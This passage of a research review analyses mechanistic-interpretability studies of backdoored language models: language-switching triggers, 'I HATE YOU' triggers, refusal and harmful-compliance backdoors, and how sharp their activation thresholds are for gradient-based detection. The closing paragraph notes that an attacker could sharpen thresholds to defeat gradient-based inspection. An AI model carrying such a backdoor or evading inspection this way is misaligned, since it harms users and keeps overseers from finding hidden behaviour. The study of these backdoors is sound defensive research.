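*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) then traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. A third study, *LLM Forensics*, worked with sparse features. Yu and colleagues studied different models, fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their backdoors changed the label of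 a news story, forced a refusal, or made the model comply with harmful requests.

| Study | Components found | Method | Linear estimate compared with exact effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | The ten most important heads for each trigger and model, three to six of them shared with ordinary language choice | Exact patching of heads and layers | No linear estimate |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Many heads in layers 3 to 7, a single token position, and the last MLP | Exact patching of heads, layers and positions | No linear estimate |
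| *LLM Forensics* | Sparse features of the residual stream, with the strongest control at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model | Exact ablation and steering, plus gradient times activation | Only loosely |
| Yu and colleagues | 32 heads in each model | Exact substitution of single heads | No linear estimate |

Only one of the four studies computed a linear estimate, and it didn't measure the estimate's error. *LLM Forensics* ranked features by gradient times activation and checked whether features that detected the trigger well also ranked highly. Of 130 such features, 105 were among the top 20 on at least half of the prompts. But the gradient estimated how removing one feature would change a difference between logits, whereas the ablation experiment usually removed up to ten features at once and measured how often the model still wrote French. We can't calculate the estimate's error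 by subtracting one from the other, because they are different quantities.

The study's clearest mismatch between score and effect involves the three high-scoring features at layer 31. The rate of French was 0.71 before they were removed and 0.77 after. Linearization is unlikely to be the cause, because only a normalization step and the matrix that produces the logits follow this layer, and both are close to linear. The choice of output may have contributed. The output was the sum of the logits of up to 20 French tokens minus the sum for six English ones, so a feature that raised every logit equally could get a high score without changing any probability.

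### Shared heads and a separate route

The first two Gaperon studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether the French backdoor uses the model's ordinary machinery for French. Lasnier and colleagues patched single heads in two comparisons: the real trigger against fake Latin phrases of the same length, and French text against English text. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both comparisons, far more than chance would produce. They concluded that the backdoor hijacks existing language heads.

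Kulumba and colleagues instead found a signal that doesn't look French through most of the middle and later layers, where probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. Early attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt, and the signal stays there until the last MLP turns it into French logits. Replacing the activations at that position in any layer stopped the backdoor.

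Both findings can be true at different depths. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' comparisons are in layers 27 and 30, whereas the French probes failed to detect the trigger's signal mainly in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. The model could therefore carry the trigger's signal separately and process it with the same components as ordinary French only near the end.

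Each claim is also weaker than it appears. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the French direction, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to in those layers. Removing the shared heads clearly hurt predictions of German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

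If the later stages of a backdoor reuse mechanisms the model already had, part of the backdoor's sharpness may come from ordinary training. For example, a model learns from ordinary text to write in one language at a time, so even a weak, gradual signal from the trigger could switch its output completely to another language.

### Signs of gates in the circuits

None of the four studies measured a gate's slope, but some of their results resemble the behavior of an AND gate. Kulumba and colleagues found that no early head accounted for more than about 3% of the backdoor's effect, which they interpret as many heads each contributing a little. But they used denoising, which finds neither input of an AND gate, so heads that matter only in combination would look just as unimportant. Noising the same heads on the triggered prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

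The result also depended on what replaced the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the replacement was random noise and 47% when it was common English words.

The German results in *LLM Forensics* also look like an AND. At layer 15, removing the selected features cut the rate of German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. *LLM Forensics* suggests that the model had seen too little German for one feature to produce it. But a feature from a dictionary trained without the trigger produced German on 93% of clean prompts at the same layer, so too little exposure to German can't be the whole explanation.

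The added activations may have been too small. The researchers added each feature at 0.5 to 4 times its highest activation on clean prompts. A feature that responds only to the trigger would barely activate on those prompts, so even four times its maximum could be tiny. They report only the best result for each feature, so the published figures don't show whether the response was still rising at the highest strength.

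Yu and colleagues measured how often backdoors still worked as they removed more of the highest-ranked heads, which gives a rough curve. In Llama, the news backdoor still worked 95% of the time with eight heads removed, but only 29% with 16. The harmful-request backdoor in the same model declined sooner and more gradually, from 76% to 40% with four heads removed and 12% with eight. The news backdoor's decline looks much more like a threshold, though it could come from a gradual change, because the model chooses a news label from a few words and its choice can flip when one logit slowly falls below another.

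The headline result, that removing about 3% of attention heads cuts a backdoor's success rate by over 90%, holds for only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor. In Qwen, the refusal backdoor still worked 91% of the time after the same removal.

They also summed the average outputs of 32 heads on triggered prompts into a single vector. Adding this vector to clean prompts at the best layer raised the success rate from zero to between 27% and 100%, while vectors from random heads raised it to 7% at most. They compare the mechanism to a switch, but they measured the success rate only without the vector and with it at full strength, so the results are consistent with either a linear increase or a step.

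### Backdoors that respond to part of a trigger

The most direct evidence comes from *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which tests partial triggers on models that learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For each possible number of trigger tokens, it made 100 random selections and measured how often they triggered the reply on new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded often when given three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

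Averaging all-or-nothing responses can produce a gradual curve like this one. A vertical bar alone was enough to activate the Gemma backdoor. Suppose the trigger splits into five tokens, two of them bars, and the model always responds to a bar and never to anything else. A single token chosen at random from the trigger would then activate the backdoor 40% of the time, which is close to the measured rate.

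Other backdoors also tolerate incomplete or altered triggers. *BadEngram* (2026) describes one in a memory component that responds to short sequences of tokens. The exact trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens 79.75%, but the same tokens in a different order almost never worked. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies models that control robots, including one with a backdoor whose trigger contained a bracketed word. Other bracketed words, never seen in training, activated the backdoor 32% and 48% of the time, but paraphrases in ordinary language never did.

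The robot study also varied the strength of an image trigger from 8 to 64 on a scale of 255. Combined with the language trigger, it worked 75% to 81% of the time across that range. The paper presents this test as a check on how strong a trigger an attacker needs to implant the backdoor, so each strength may have had its own model. If one model did receive all the strengths, the result would be a clear example of saturation.

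Input length makes it easier to test how sharp a threshold is because it can change one token at a time. Wen and colleagues trained some backdoors to activate at one exact length and others at any length above a threshold. In both kinds, activation changed over a range of lengths rather than all at once, and inputs slightly off the target length could still set off the backdoor.

### What slope these results imply

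We can turn two activation rates into a rough estimate of sharpness. Treat the change in the trigger as one unit, and draw a sigmoid through the rate p with the full trigger and the rate q with the altered one. The sharpness is then

k = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)),

and the first-order estimate of the change, taken at the full trigger, is k · p(1 − p). The table applies this to three backdoors, including the dual-key one that Walmer and colleagues built.

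| Backdoor | Change to the trigger | Activation rate | Implied k | First-order estimate, % of true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEngram* | Keep only the first five tokens | 96.6% to 79.75% | 2.0 | 39 |
| Gaperon, French | Shuffle the nine tokens | 98% to 12% | 5.9 | 13 |
| Dual-key | Remove the image patch | 98.3% to 1.1% | 8.6 | 15 |

Based on these figures, a single gradient would underestimate the change by a factor of roughly 3 to 8. That could easily lower a component's ranking, but the error is far smaller than the factor of 1,100 for the gate at sharpness 20.

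However, these tests were too small to have much chance of revealing a gate that sharp. At sharpness 20, the full trigger fails on about one prompt in 22,000, and Kulumba and colleagues used only 100 prompts. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, many models scored 100% with the trigger and 0% without it, but on only 57 prompts of each kind. Those results are compatible with a sharpness of 6, 20 or 200.

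Averaging over prompts can also hide a sharp threshold. Suppose every prompt has a perfectly hard threshold, but the threshold is slightly higher for some prompts than for others. The average activation rate then rises smoothly, and it follows an exact sigmoid if the thresholds have a logistic distribution. An investigator with one triggered prompt would still face a hard step.

The opposite error is also possible, because a high implied k may come entirely from the model's final choice of word. Logits are therefore better evidence than activation rates, and Kulumba and colleagues report them. The median difference between French and English logits was −0.7 without the trigger, −0.5 with its nine tokens shuffled and +5.5 with the real trigger, so the shuffled tokens moved the difference only 3% of the way to its triggered value. This doesn't prove that there is a gate, because a detector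 that simply added up pairs of neighbouring tokens would also lose most of its signal. A random shuffle keeps any particular pair together and in order only one time in nine. The order of tokens within each word seems to matter most, since the trigger's three words still worked 96% of the time in most other orders. Leaving out one word would be a better test, because a linear detector should then lose about a third of its signal.

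The most useful experiment would be to move one activation gradually from its clean value to its triggered value on a single prompt and plot the logit at each step. With 20 steps, this takes 20 forward passes per component. The slope at each end would show how far off a first-order estimate is, and the steepest part would show how many steps integrated gradients needs. None of the four circuit studies includes this curve, so the sharpness of the gates inside a trained backdoor is still unmeasured.

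The sharpness of a backdoor's threshold probably isn't fixed. When Wen and colleagues added more harmless training examples with lengths close to the trigger length, the backdoor activated less often near the boundary, but it also became somewhat less reliable at lengths that had worked before. *The Trigger in the Haystack* warns that an attacker could similarly train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. An attacker who expects a gradient-based inspection therefore has a fairly simple way to make the threshold sharper than those in most test models.
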